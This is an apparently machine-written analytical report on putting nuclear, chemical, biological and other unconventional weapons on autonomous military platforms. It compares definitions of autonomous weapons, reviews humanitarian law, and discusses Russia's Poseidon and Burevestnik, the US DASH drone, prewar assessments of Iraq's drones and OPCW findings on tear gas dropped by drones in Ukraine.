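# Unconventional Weapons on Autonomous Military Platforms: Feasibility, Command and International Rules

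## What counts as an autonomous platform and an unconventional weapon

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. The best-known examples are aerial drones and loitering munitions (expendable aircraft that circle over an area until they find something to strike), which carry ordinary explosive warheads. A vehicle with nobody aboard could in principle carry an unconventional weapon instead, meaning a nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapon, or a device that harms by laser, microwave, sound or fire. Armed forces have tested or used most of these weapons. This report examines whether they could be given to machines that pick their own targets, who would command them, and what international rules would apply.

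Uncrewed vehicles are already common in war. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and most of them depend on a continuous link to a human operator. Governments have not settled the rules for machines that work without that link. In November 2026 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, agreed to spend two more years working out an instrument. They left open whether it would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). International forums also have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026),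 a briefing for members of the US Congress.

### Platform, payload and targeting software

An armed drone has three parts that public debate often confuses. The platform is the vehicle, and the payload is what it carries to produce an effect, usually a warhead. The targeting software turns sensor data into a decision about what to strike, and it may run on the vehicle or on a computer many miles away. Each part can change independently. A ground crew can fit the same airframe with a camera or an explosive charge, and a programmer can install new software without changing the airframe or the payload.

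Different bodies of law apply to different parts of a weapon system. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban a payload whatever carries it, so the ban still applies when software replaces a pilot. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have focused mainly on how the software finds and attacks a target. "Uncrewed" means only that nobody is aboard the platform, and a pilot may still be steering it remotely.

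CSIS argues that official definitions focus too much on the drone or munition and too little on the software directing it, which can already merge sensor feeds and assign tasks across many vehicles. It would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. If the test is who selects the target, the location of the computer should make no difference. But CSIS also wants the rules to cover any agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction, which would include a good deal of planning software that never selects a target.

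### From remote control to autonomy

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), provides the fullest official vocabulary. It classifies weapons by the operator's role in targeting rather than by the machine's sophistication. A remotely operated platform is one that a person elsewhere actively controls. A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though it may track and rank those targets, time the shot and home in. An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

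A "preprogrammed" vehicle follows a route and strikes a point that people fixed before launch. The term is useful, although it is not one of the directive's categories. Such a vehicle navigates automatically and may fly for hours out of contact, but it does not choose its target, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the sense relevant here.

Many writers speak instead of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. A person in the loop selects the targets, a person on the loop watches and can halt an attack, and a person out of the loop does neither after activation. The Congressional Research Service maps these phrases onto the American categories and treats human-supervised weapons as distinct from autonomous ones. The directive, however, counts an operator-supervised weapon as autonomous because the machine will select and attack targets unless somebody intervenes. When a single release can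 do great harm, the supervisor has to notice any error before the release, and the directive's classification reflects this dependence on timely intervention.

The wording changed slightly between editions, from "a human operator" in 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time, to "an operator" in 2023. The meaning is the same, since the newer glossary defines an operator as a person. A larger revision may follow. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

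A weapon's category depends on how people operate it as well as on what it can technically do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. Inspecting the hardware would not reveal which description applied on a given day.

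Claims about existing autonomous weapons are hard to verify, and the number in service is disputed, partly because definitions differ. A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone without a data link against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this. Ukrainian intelligence has called Russia's V2U munition autonomous. CSIS is inconsistent about Russia, writing in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on an individual vehicle and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

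The US distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not, because an operator who names a model leaves the machine to choose the individual vehicles. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but which has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the operator's selection has lapsed. If it has lapsed, the weapon has changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous in flight, even though its hardware, software and orders are the same.

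### Three definitions compared

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has been drafting its own description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) describes such a system as one or more weapons combined with technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if a person sets the parameters of the target, or if someone uses it to injure people or damage objects without killing anyone. The text also allows the group to change the description or exclude certain types of system later. Consensus on the draft was provisional.

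In a 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The user does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

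The three agree that telling a machine what kind of thing to attack is not the same as selecting a target. The ICRC builds this distinction into its idea of a target profile, the GGE text includes it in a rider, and the Department of Defense makes it by ruling that a general class of targets is not a specific target group.

The GGE's description adds the verb "identify", which could become a real difference from the American text. A government might argue that a weapon falls outside the GGE's description whenever a person identifies the target, even if the machine does everything else. That argument is harder to make under the American text, because its glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement.

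The definitions differ more clearly in what they exclude. The Department of Defense directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. The GGE draft has no such list but leaves room for one. The ICRC's definition has no exception for mines, and a mine fits it fairly well. The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. The American officials were deciding which programmes require senior approval within their department, while the ICRC wants states to accept new law. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports the ICRC's call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

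The directive covers "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic" force, and the GGE's wording on injury and damage has a similar effect, so an autonomous system carrying a microwave emitter or an irritant could meet either definition. None of the three definitions depends on the payload, although an opening phrase in the GGE on LAWS draft, still in square brackets, would limit its description to the scope of the CCW.

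### What makes a weapon unconventional

No treaty defines an "unconventional weapon". Weapons are governed by separate agreements, each with its own definition of what it covers, and no rules apply to unconventional weapons as a class. Protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) regulate incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers, though people often call both unconventional. American military doctrine uses "unconventional warfare" to mean support for resistance movements, regardless of the type of weapon. In the loose sense that suits a survey, the term covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as well as weapons that harm by beam, sound, heat or fire, but it has no legal consequence.

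The term "weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) has a firmer basis. In 1948 the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments defined WMD, which lay outside its remit, as atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with comparable destructive effect. The UN General Assembly has since repeated this definition. The word "lethal" excludes chemicals that only irritate. Because the clause on future weapons is open-ended and depends on effect, some writers ask whether a very large drone swarm could qualify.

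Armed forces more often use the term CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Smith (2026), in *DOW Updates CBRN Survivability Requirements*, reports that a revised Pentagon policy requires mission-critical acquisition programmes to build in the ability to survive in CBRN environments. As in this policy, the term usually refers to hazards that troops and equipment must withstand, which can include a leak from a damaged chemical plant as well as an attack. Lasers, microwaves, acoustic devices and incendiaries fall outside CBRN. They also fall outside the 1948 list unless one of them reaches the destructive scale of the weapons named there.

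### What it would mean to "adopt" such a weapon

Putting an unconventional weapon on an autonomous system raises questions of feasibility, motive and law. The platform must be able to lift, power and deliver the payload. A government that could build such a system may still judge it too dangerous to let out of its hands, or less useful than an ordinary bomb. The law may also forbid it. The answers can differ for the same weapon. A small drone can easily lift a tear-gas grenade, but soldiers may not use tear gas as a method of warfare. A laser that burns out another drone raises few legal objections, but it may need too much electricity for a small airframe.

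The verb "adopt" is also ambiguous. Usually, people fit the weapon to the platform. Officials buy it, a crew loads it, and a person decides to use that kind of weapon, even if software later picks the target. In the second sense, software chooses among several payloads, aboard one vehicle or across a force. CSIS expects command software eventually to handle the whole sequence from detection to "the selection and employment of kinetic and non-kinetic effectors", which would include this choice.

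Existing definitions fit that second case badly because they depend on who selects the target, not who selects the weapon. Under the American directive, a drone that attacks only targets chosen by a person would still be semi-autonomous even if it decided for itself whether to use an explosive or an incendiary charge. The GGE on LAWS draft allows for a mixed load by referring to "one or more weapons", but it does not include choosing between them in its list of tasks. Its proposed limits on scale cover target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, but not the payload. The draft would also stop a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, but this would cover the choice of weapon only if states agreed that the payload is a mission parameter.

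### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, old or new. According to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), its obligations fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Three IHL rules govern the conduct of attacks. They appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and states widely accept them as customary law.

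Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that the attacker cannot aim at a specific military objective or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. An autonomous weapon can violate this rule by misidentifying a bus as an armoured vehicle, an error that better software would help prevent. It can also identify its target correctly and still violate the rule because its payload spreads to civilians nearby, which better software would not fix.

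Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker expects incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must judge each attack on the information available at the time. Someone who launches a weapon that may strike hours later, at a place nobody has yet chosen, has to make that judgement about a range of possible attacks. A payload with slow or spreading effects makes the outcome even harder to forecast.

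Planners and commanders must take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choosing means and methods that minimise civilian harm, warning civilians when circumstances permit, and cancelling or suspending an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful or the harm would be excessive. The choice of means includes the payload, so software that picks among payloads would be carrying out part of a duty that the law places on people. Suspending an attack requires a working communications link, or a machine that can recognise the changed situation and stop.

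### Four weapons on the boundary

A sea mine explodes when a passing ship sets off its sensors. It selects and engages its target without an operator, which meets the ICRC's description, but the Department of Defense directive excludes mines by name. Its status under the GGE draft is arguable. A simple contact mine hardly identifies anything, whereas a mine that compares a ship's noise with a stored pattern comes close to doing so, and the group has kept the option of exclusion open.

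A cruise missile with fixed coordinates travels much farther than a mine and performs more complicated manoeuvres, but it falls outside all three definitions of autonomy because people chose its target before launch. If the intended occupants have left the building and a family has moved in, the missile will still strike. The error is then in the information people had, not in a choice made by the missile. A nuclear warhead would make the missile a WMD but would not make it more autonomous.

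A drone is not autonomous under any definition when a soldier flies it by video link, sees the target and drops an irritant grenade into a trench. The payload is the problem, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids riot control agents as a method of warfare. The grenade is unconventional in the loose sense, but an agent that only irritates is not a WMD under the 1948 formula, which refers to lethal chemicals. A new treaty on autonomous weapons would not change the legal status of this case.

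The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, loiters over an area, detects radar emissions and dives at the source. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the American definition, and the case is strong because the operator chooses a class of target and a search area, while the munition finds the particular radar. Under the GGE's provision on target parameters, a weapon can still count as autonomous when a person has told it to look for radars. The Harpy's long service suggests that autonomy in weapons is not entirely new, although a radar emits a signal that makes it easier to identify than a tank or a soldier. A payload whose effects spread well beyond the radar site would not make the Harpy more autonomous, but one wrong match could harm far more people.

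## Nuclear weapons on vehicles without a crew

Ballistic and cruise missiles have carried nuclear weapons without a crew since the 1950s. Uncrewed vehicles that carry a nuclear weapon on patrol, or take days to reach their target, are much rarer. They require commanders to keep control of a warhead for a long time with nobody on board.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish launch platforms from delivery vehicles. A launch platform, such as a bomber or submarine, carries nuclear weapons and can return with them. A delivery vehicle, such as a missile or torpedo, takes the warhead from the platform to the target and does not return. Launch platforms have historically had crews. A government that fires a missile has usually decided to strike, but one that sends a bomber on patrol usually has not, and the bomber's crew helps it keep that decision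 open.

### An American drone with a nuclear depth charge

In the 1960s, the US Navy bought a small uncrewed helicopter called DASH (Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter). The Navy was bringing old destroyers back into service against Soviet submarines, and their decks were too small for a full-size helicopter. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the Navy wanted an aircraft that could carry two torpedoes or a nuclear depth bomb and attack a submarine before it came within striking distance of American ships. The manufacturer, Gyrodyne, adapted a light helicopter it had designed for pilots shot down behind enemy lines. The drone made its first free flight with nobody aboard on 12 August 1960, according to the Patuxent River Naval Air Museum's *QH-50 Drone Anti-submarine Helicopter*.

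According to the Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation, in a DASH attack an officer on deck would hand control of the airborne drone to a controller inside the ship, who would follow it on radar while sonar showed the submarine's position. The controller would steer the drone until the two positions matched. Once the crew had identified the target as an enemy submarine, the controller would operate the arming and release switches to drop either homing torpedoes or a nuclear depth charge. DASH was therefore remotely operated and had no autonomy in choosing targets.

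The company had delivered more than 377 of the later model, the QH-50D, by October 1969, according to the foundation. The drone was designed to carry the nuclear depth charge, among other weapons, but this does not establish that any ship ever launched one with a live nuclear charge. The US Navy retired DASH from its frontline ships in 1969, and the Japanese navy kept a shipborne version until 1977, according to *Gyrodyne DSN / QH-50 DASH*.

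The United States also worked on a nuclear-powered cruise missile under Project Pluto. It abandoned the work in 1964 because of the safety and environmental risks, including uncontrolled radioactive contamination, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. Russia has since returned to nuclear propulsion for two weapons, one underwater and one airborne.

### What Russia claims for Poseidon

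Poseidon, earlier called Status-6, is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, which a submarine would launch far from the target. It became publicly known in 2015, when Russian television filmed a page about it in a briefing book at a meeting between President Vladimir Putin and defence industry representatives, according to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025). Putin confirmed the programme in March 2018, calling it a response to American missile defences, which a torpedo avoids by staying under water. He named aircraft carrier groups and coastal sites as its targets.

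Few firm specifications exist for Russia's Poseidon torpedo. bne IntelliNews' *Russia tests nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, Putin says* (2025) gives the range, speed and depth that Putin and Russian state media have claimed. Reports disagree most about the warhead, with figures from about 2 to 100 megatons, according to *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. The Federation of American Scientists' yearly estimate, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), mentions only a rumour of a large yield, possibly several megatons.

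| Feature | Figure in circulation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | A reactor a hundred times smaller than a submarine's | Putin's statement |
| Range | 10,000 km | Putin and state media |
| Speed | About 185 km/h (100 knots) | Putin and state media. TWZ suspects exaggeration, and Horowitz and colleagues calculate with 70 knots |
| Depth | 1,000 m | Putin's statement |
| Size | 20 to 24 m long, roughly 100 tonnes | Media reports and open-source assessments |
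| Warhead | 2 megatons in many reports, far more in some | Unconfirmed estimates |

Russian propagandists have claimed that a Poseidon explosion could raise a tsunami large enough to destroy Britain. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) rejects this, citing calculations and modelling which found that an underwater nuclear explosion cannot produce a catastrophic radioactive tsunami. A large warhead detonated in a harbour would still destroy the harbour and could contaminate the surrounding coast.

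### The test of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 Putin told wounded soldiers in a Moscow hospital that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before. By his account, a submarine launched the vehicle with a starting engine, and the vehicle's reactor then came on and ran for "a certain period of time". He called this a first. He gave neither the duration nor the distance in the remarks the Kremlin published.

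TWZ found no independent verification and few of the ship and aircraft movements that normally accompany such a trial. But one analyst, Thord Are Iversen, spotted six unidentified ships that day off Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago where Russia has tested many weapons. He called the finding preliminary. If Putin's account is accurate, the propulsion works at sea for at least a short time. It would take much more evidence to show that Poseidon can cross an ocean, navigate accurately at the end of the journey and escape ships hunting it.

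The earlier record is patchy. Kristensen and colleagues date the start of underwater trials to December 2018 and list an apparently aborted test in November 2022 and the launch of a mock-up in January 2023. Russian state media reported that month that industry had manufactured the first batch. In March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues still did not believe the weapon was operational, and they give 2027 as the scheduled delivery date. The Insider is more sceptical, writing that nobody has confirmed the existence of a finished, deployable weapon. It adds that, if the declared characteristics are true, Russia cannot test the complete system without risking an environmental catastrophe.

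### Belgorod and Khabarovsk

The evidence for the submarines is better because people can photograph them. The Russian navy received the first Poseidon carrier, Belgorod, in July 2022, after shipbuilders reworked the hull of a cruise-missile submarine. Russia has described it as a research vessel. According to most accounts, it can carry six Poseidons, although The Insider reports four launch tubes.

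Khabarovsk belongs to a new class that Russia designed for the torpedo. Work on it began in July 2014, and the navy was supposed to have it by 2020, but the shipyard launched it only in November 2025. It first went to sea on 16 August 2026, for trials in the White Sea, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*. The news came from Russian military blogs, and neither the shipyard nor state media had announced it. Three days later Belkin (2026), in *Носитель российского "оружия Судного дня" отправился в море*, reported the voyage for the state outlet Vesti, relying on a foreign magazine that gave the date as 17 August. The Insider published a social media photograph that shows the submarine in the White Sea on 17 August.

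Khabarovsk is due to join the Pacific Fleet, and Grey Dynamics' *Signal and Substance* gives the end of 2026 as the commissioning target. The schedule for a sister ship, Orenburg, is less certain. Kristensen and colleagues report a planned delivery by 2027, but The Barents Observer writes that construction began only last year and that nobody has published a launch date. Khabarovsk took 11 years to build before its launch, so 2027 looks optimistic. According to Honrada's *Новая российская подводная лодка с ядерными торпедами будет искать бреши*, the naval analyst Norman Polmar expects Russia to build 30 Poseidons for four submarines.

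The expense of these submarines raises doubt about Poseidon's range, because Russia could launch a torpedo with almost unlimited range from its own coast. UNIAN's *РФ спустила на воду новий носій ядерних "Посейдонів"* cites analysts who conclude that the Russian military may not fully trust the weapon's real capabilities. However, UNIAN is a Ukrainian agency reporting on an enemy's weapon, and there is a more ordinary explanation. A submarine can hide its torpedoes from a first strike and release them closer to the target.

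### Burevestnik, the nuclear-powered cruise missile

Burevestnik is a new missile based on the same idea as Project Pluto. A reactor would let it fly far longer than a missile that burns fuel, so it could approach from directions that defenders do not watch. Russia tested it on 21 October 2025, a week before the announced Poseidon test, and claimed a flight of 14,000 km. According to the data site *Nuclear Arsenal of Russia*, nobody has independently verified the distance, and deployment is not expected before 2027.

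Satellite images offer some independent evidence of preparations. Kristensen and colleagues describe a suspected missile base, apparently for Burevestnik, where builders had completed four of nine launcher garages by March 2026. The base is beside a nuclear warhead store, an unusual place for Russia to put launchers. UNITED24 Media links the missile to a 2019 radiation accident at Nyonoksa and cites Western experts who consider the missile detectable and strategically pointless. Any nuclear-powered vehicle without a crew poses a similar risk, because a crash can release radioactive material even if the warhead never explodes.

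Putin appears to value both projects highly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that he is far more interested in testing them, and in deploying a new medium-range missile, than in modernising the ordinary nuclear forces. The share of modern weapons in those forces fell from 95 to 92 percent last year.

### Whether Poseidon is an autonomous weapon

The Poseidon torpedo, which news reports routinely call autonomous, probably does navigate by itself. After launch it would travel for many hours with no one steering. But if an officer has already entered the position of a port or naval base, it is no more an autonomous weapon than a preprogrammed cruise missile, however long it travels.

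Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that Poseidon could select its own targets, but they did find a Russian article suggesting that it might use artificial intelligence to evade anti-submarine forces. The submarine analyst H. I. Sutton disputes this. He expects simple operating modes and fairly direct routes, because simple systems are more reliable. Even if Poseidon could evade those forces, it would be changing only its route and not its target.

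Putin's reference to aircraft carrier groups is harder to fit into this account. Ships move, and a torpedo that needs hours to arrive must either receive new positions from people or find the ships with its own sensors. The American directive would probably class it as semi-autonomous if an officer assigned it a particular carrier group, but if it searched an area for any carrier, it would be an autonomous nuclear weapon. No public evidence indicates that Russia has built a torpedo that can search this way, and Putin's phrase is too vague to show whether it has.

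Outside analysts also do not know whether Russia could recall Poseidon or give it a different target after launch. This matters because two governments could agree to a ceasefire while the nuclear torpedo was still on its way to one of them. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that at 70 knots it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, about 57 hours from the Barents Sea, and more than ten hours from near Bermuda. At the 100 knots that Russian sources claim, the journey from the Denmark Strait would take about 29 hours.

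A recall order would ease the problem only if it reached the weapon. Radio works badly under water, and any channel that carries orders to recall the weapon or change its target can fail or give an intruder a way in. A Poseidon that waited at sea before attacking, as TWZ thinks its propulsion should allow, would depend on communications even more, because it would also need an order to strike. Honrada repeats a suggestion that Perimeter, Russia's semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation, could give that order, but this is speculation.

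### Why an insecure nuclear state might want uncrewed delivery

Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states with the least confidence in their nuclear forces have the most to gain from uncrewed delivery. Their argument starts from the fear of a disarming strike. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, which means enough weapons surviving an attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return. A government that expects to lose its missiles and command posts in the first hour may accept a good deal of risk for weapons that would survive, while a government sure of its second-strike capability has little reason to accept new risks.

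Fear in this sense does not depend on the size of the arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues estimate Russia's military stockpile at about 4,400 nuclear warheads, but Russian leaders have long believed that American missile defences may one day stop their retaliation. Poseidon is consistent with the argument, although prestige would also explain it. The Insider also mentions accusations that officials have used the programme to siphon off state funds.

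The next premise is that aircraft can stay in the air longer without a crew. Aircraft are safer from a surprise attack in the air than on a runway, but crews get tired. B-2 pilots have flown American bombing missions of up to 40 hours, whereas uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 hours and could stay up for several days with refuelling. A government could also keep armed drones near an opponent for longer to signal resolve. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 64-day endurance record for a refuelled aircraft, but a Cessna 172 set it in 1958 with people aboard, so it shows how long an engine can run more than it shows the advantage of removing the crew.

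Uncrewed vehicles must also get through the enemy's defences. The Poseidon torpedo would pass beneath missile defences. A cheap drone bomber might give a poorer state a longer reach than it could otherwise afford, but Horowitz and colleagues concede that a cheap aircraft is less likely to survive air defences, which weakens the case for those states. A torpedo can attack only targets on or near the coast, so it cannot reach inland command centres, missile silos or most cities. The researchers conclude that Poseidon would add only marginally to Russia's deterrence, though it could add more for a country whose enemy keeps most of its important sites by the sea.

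A leader who fears a coup may also prefer weapons that a few trusted people can control to bombers whose crews might refuse an order or join the plotters. This domestic motive applies even without an external enemy capable of a disarming strike. Such a leader may want uncrewed weapons because no crew can refuse an order, which is the same reason they worry everyone else.

### Losing control of the vehicle

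Nuclear forces are supposed to fire whenever the leadership orders it and never without such an order. A crew helps prevent unauthorized firing because people aboard can disable a weapon, question a strange order or cut off a faulty computer. On an uncrewed patrol, that protection would depend on a radio link and the software. Designers can encrypt the link and program the aircraft to return home when it fails, but neither measure is certain to work. In 2011 an American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, crashed in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology. The United States would also have lost any nuclear weapon the drone was carrying.

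Enemies may also jam or hack the vehicle. Cutting its communications would block some intrusions, but maintenance equipment on the ground could still infect its software, and its owners could no longer recall it. This trade-off between isolation and control is the hardest one for an uncrewed launch platform. Horowitz and colleagues warn that, at worst, a third party could take over one state's weapon and use it against another state to start a war between them.

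Ordinary software errors are a more familiar danger. In 2007, eight American F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the international date line, because programmers had not foreseen how the crossing would affect the software. Testing reduces such errors, but Horowitz and colleagues regard error-free software as unrealistic outside very narrow applications. A nuclear vehicle that chose its own target could also strike the wrong country after a deliberate launch.

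### The missile alternative

Missiles already offer most of the advantages of an uncrewed nuclear vehicle. A ballistic missile has no crew to tire, and people keep physical control of it until they decide to fire. After launch it reaches its target far sooner than a torpedo, which leaves less time for it to go astray or for the war to change before it arrives. Putting missiles on submarines solves much of the problem of protecting them from attack, because submarines are hard to find.

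Poseidon would add little to Russia's existing nuclear forces. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 892 warheads deployed on land-based ballistic missiles and 704 on submarines. Its strategic missiles are ready to launch within minutes. If Polmar is right about the planned fleet, Poseidon would eventually add 30 warheads that arrive a day or more later and cannot travel inland. Richard Connolly, a specialist in Russian defence policy, calls it a niche capability for the most extreme scenarios, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, which reports on a Telegraph article. William Alberque, a former arms-control official for NATO and the United States, thinks the uncertainty it creates for opponents adds to its value.

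Missiles are a weaker alternative for a government that has few of them, cannot hide them and lacks quiet submarines. Such a government has the strongest motive to try uncrewed delivery. It is also likely to have less money for the testing and secure communications that might make the attempt tolerable. A large accident, or a patrol mistaken for an attack, could provoke the attack it feared.

### American reluctance

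The United States has more secure forces and has shown little interest in putting nuclear weapons on vehicles without a crew. In a 2013 plan for remotely piloted aircraft, the Air Force wrote that nuclear strike might not be technically feasible for them without new safeguards, and that it might not consider the mission even then. The question became more concrete with the B-21, a new nuclear-capable bomber that designers reportedly intended to fly with or without a crew. General Robin Rand, then commander of the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said in 2016 that the service planned to fly it with a crew. "I like the man in the loop," he added, particularly for the nuclear mission.

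These statements reflect the views of the service and one of its generals at the time, and a later commander could decide differently. Not every government has shared this reluctance. In 2012 a Russian air force general said that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Unlike Poseidon, such a bomber could patrol with its weapons and return, so its owners would have to trust the link and the software on every flight, even when nobody intended to attack.

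## Chemical, biological and radiological weapons on drones

Few governments have a nuclear warhead to put on a drone. Chemical and biological weapons can be carried by smaller, less specialised aircraft, so the aircraft alone is poor evidence of a weapon. American intelligence agencies wrongly inferred from a drone that Iraq had a biological weapon. In Ukraine, investigators have worked back from a chemical found in a trench to the drone that dropped it and the people who flew it.

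### Iraq's drones before the 2003 war

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for policymakers, that Iraq was developing drones and probably intended to use them to deliver biological weapons. Air Force intelligence analysts dissented because they thought the newest drone's small size suggested it was meant for reconnaissance, although they accepted that any such aircraft could carry chemical or biological agents. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq could use the drones for a biological attack. He said that Iraq had declared a range of 80 km, but that American agencies had detected a test flight of 500 km on autopilot.

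The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq made biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and UN inspectors later learned that it had also tried to turn a MiG-21 fighter into a pilotless aircraft to deliver them. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons, found no stockpile beyond a small number of old chemical munitions. In its 2004 report, the group recorded no evidence that Iraq had meant its newer small drones to carry chemical or biological agents.

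The long test flight suggested that Iraq had understated its drone's capabilities, but it could not show the drone's purpose. To show that Iraq had a weapons programme, the agencies would have needed evidence of an agent, work to fit it to the aircraft and a plan to use it. Iraq's record before 1991 made it easy to assume the elements for which they lacked evidence.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping gas grenades from drones to drive soldiers out of trenches and dugouts into the open, where other weapons can hit them. It has taken the accusation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. In its *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW said such attacks were not widespread in 2022 and increased after Russian forces received a new type of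 gas grenade at the end of 2023.

Ukraine had counted more than 6,900 cases by February 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine presents to OPCW evidence of Russia's gross violations*, and more than 10,640 by that August, according to Ammon News' *Enforcing Accountability for Violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Ukrainian delegation gave a figure of more than 12,500 in March 2026. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, reported for the Associated Press that the total had reached 14,000 by November 2026 and that soldiers had needed medical attention in 3,000 of those cases. The total therefore rose by about 620 cases a month between February and August 2025, but by fewer than 200 a month between March and November 2026. Either the attacks have become less frequent or Ukraine is recording fewer of them.

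Outsiders have checked very few of these cases, and the Ukrainian army often does not know what its soldiers breathed in. It had identified the substance in only 15 of the 323 cases it recorded in October 2024, a Ukrainian colonel told The Kyiv Independent (*UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*). He blamed a shortage of expensive detectors.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) reports a finding by Dutch and German intelligence services that Russian forces also use a choking agent, which is more toxic than tear gas and can kill in enclosed spaces. The services said Russian forces drop it from drones too, according to The Star's *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025). The OPCW's three published reports on Ukraine confirm only CS,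 the common tear gas, so the claim about the choking agent depends on intelligence.

Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusations "absolutely groundless and unsubstantiated", according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*, and said that in July 2025 Moscow had asked the OPCW for technical help with its own allegations. Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW has denied that Ukrainian forces use gas grenades or any other riot control agent. In May 2024 the OPCW considered both sides' claims insufficiently substantiated. It has published three reports since then, all in response to requests from Ukraine.

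### What the OPCW confirmed

The first report concerns an incident on 20 September 2024, when five border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone approach and then an object hit the ground. A soldier who went to look found a grenade in the trench, smelled something pungent and left with streaming eyes. Ukrainian investigators arrived two days later and filmed themselves collecting the grenade and two soil samples, one from beside the grenade and one from farther along the trench for comparison. They later gave the grenade and both samples to a visiting OPCW team.

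Because the OPCW team had not collected the samples itself, its findings depended heavily on whether it could trust the account of where they came from and how they had been handled. The OPCW (2024) reports that its inspectors examined the seals, compared the paperwork with the date and location data in the video files, and read the messages that soldiers had sent up the chain of command. They also interviewed four people with only an interpreter present. Two laboratories then analysed the samples independently. Both found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it, and one also found a trace in the comparison soil.

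A second report, in February 2025, covered three incidents from October 2024. Laboratories again found CS in each, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

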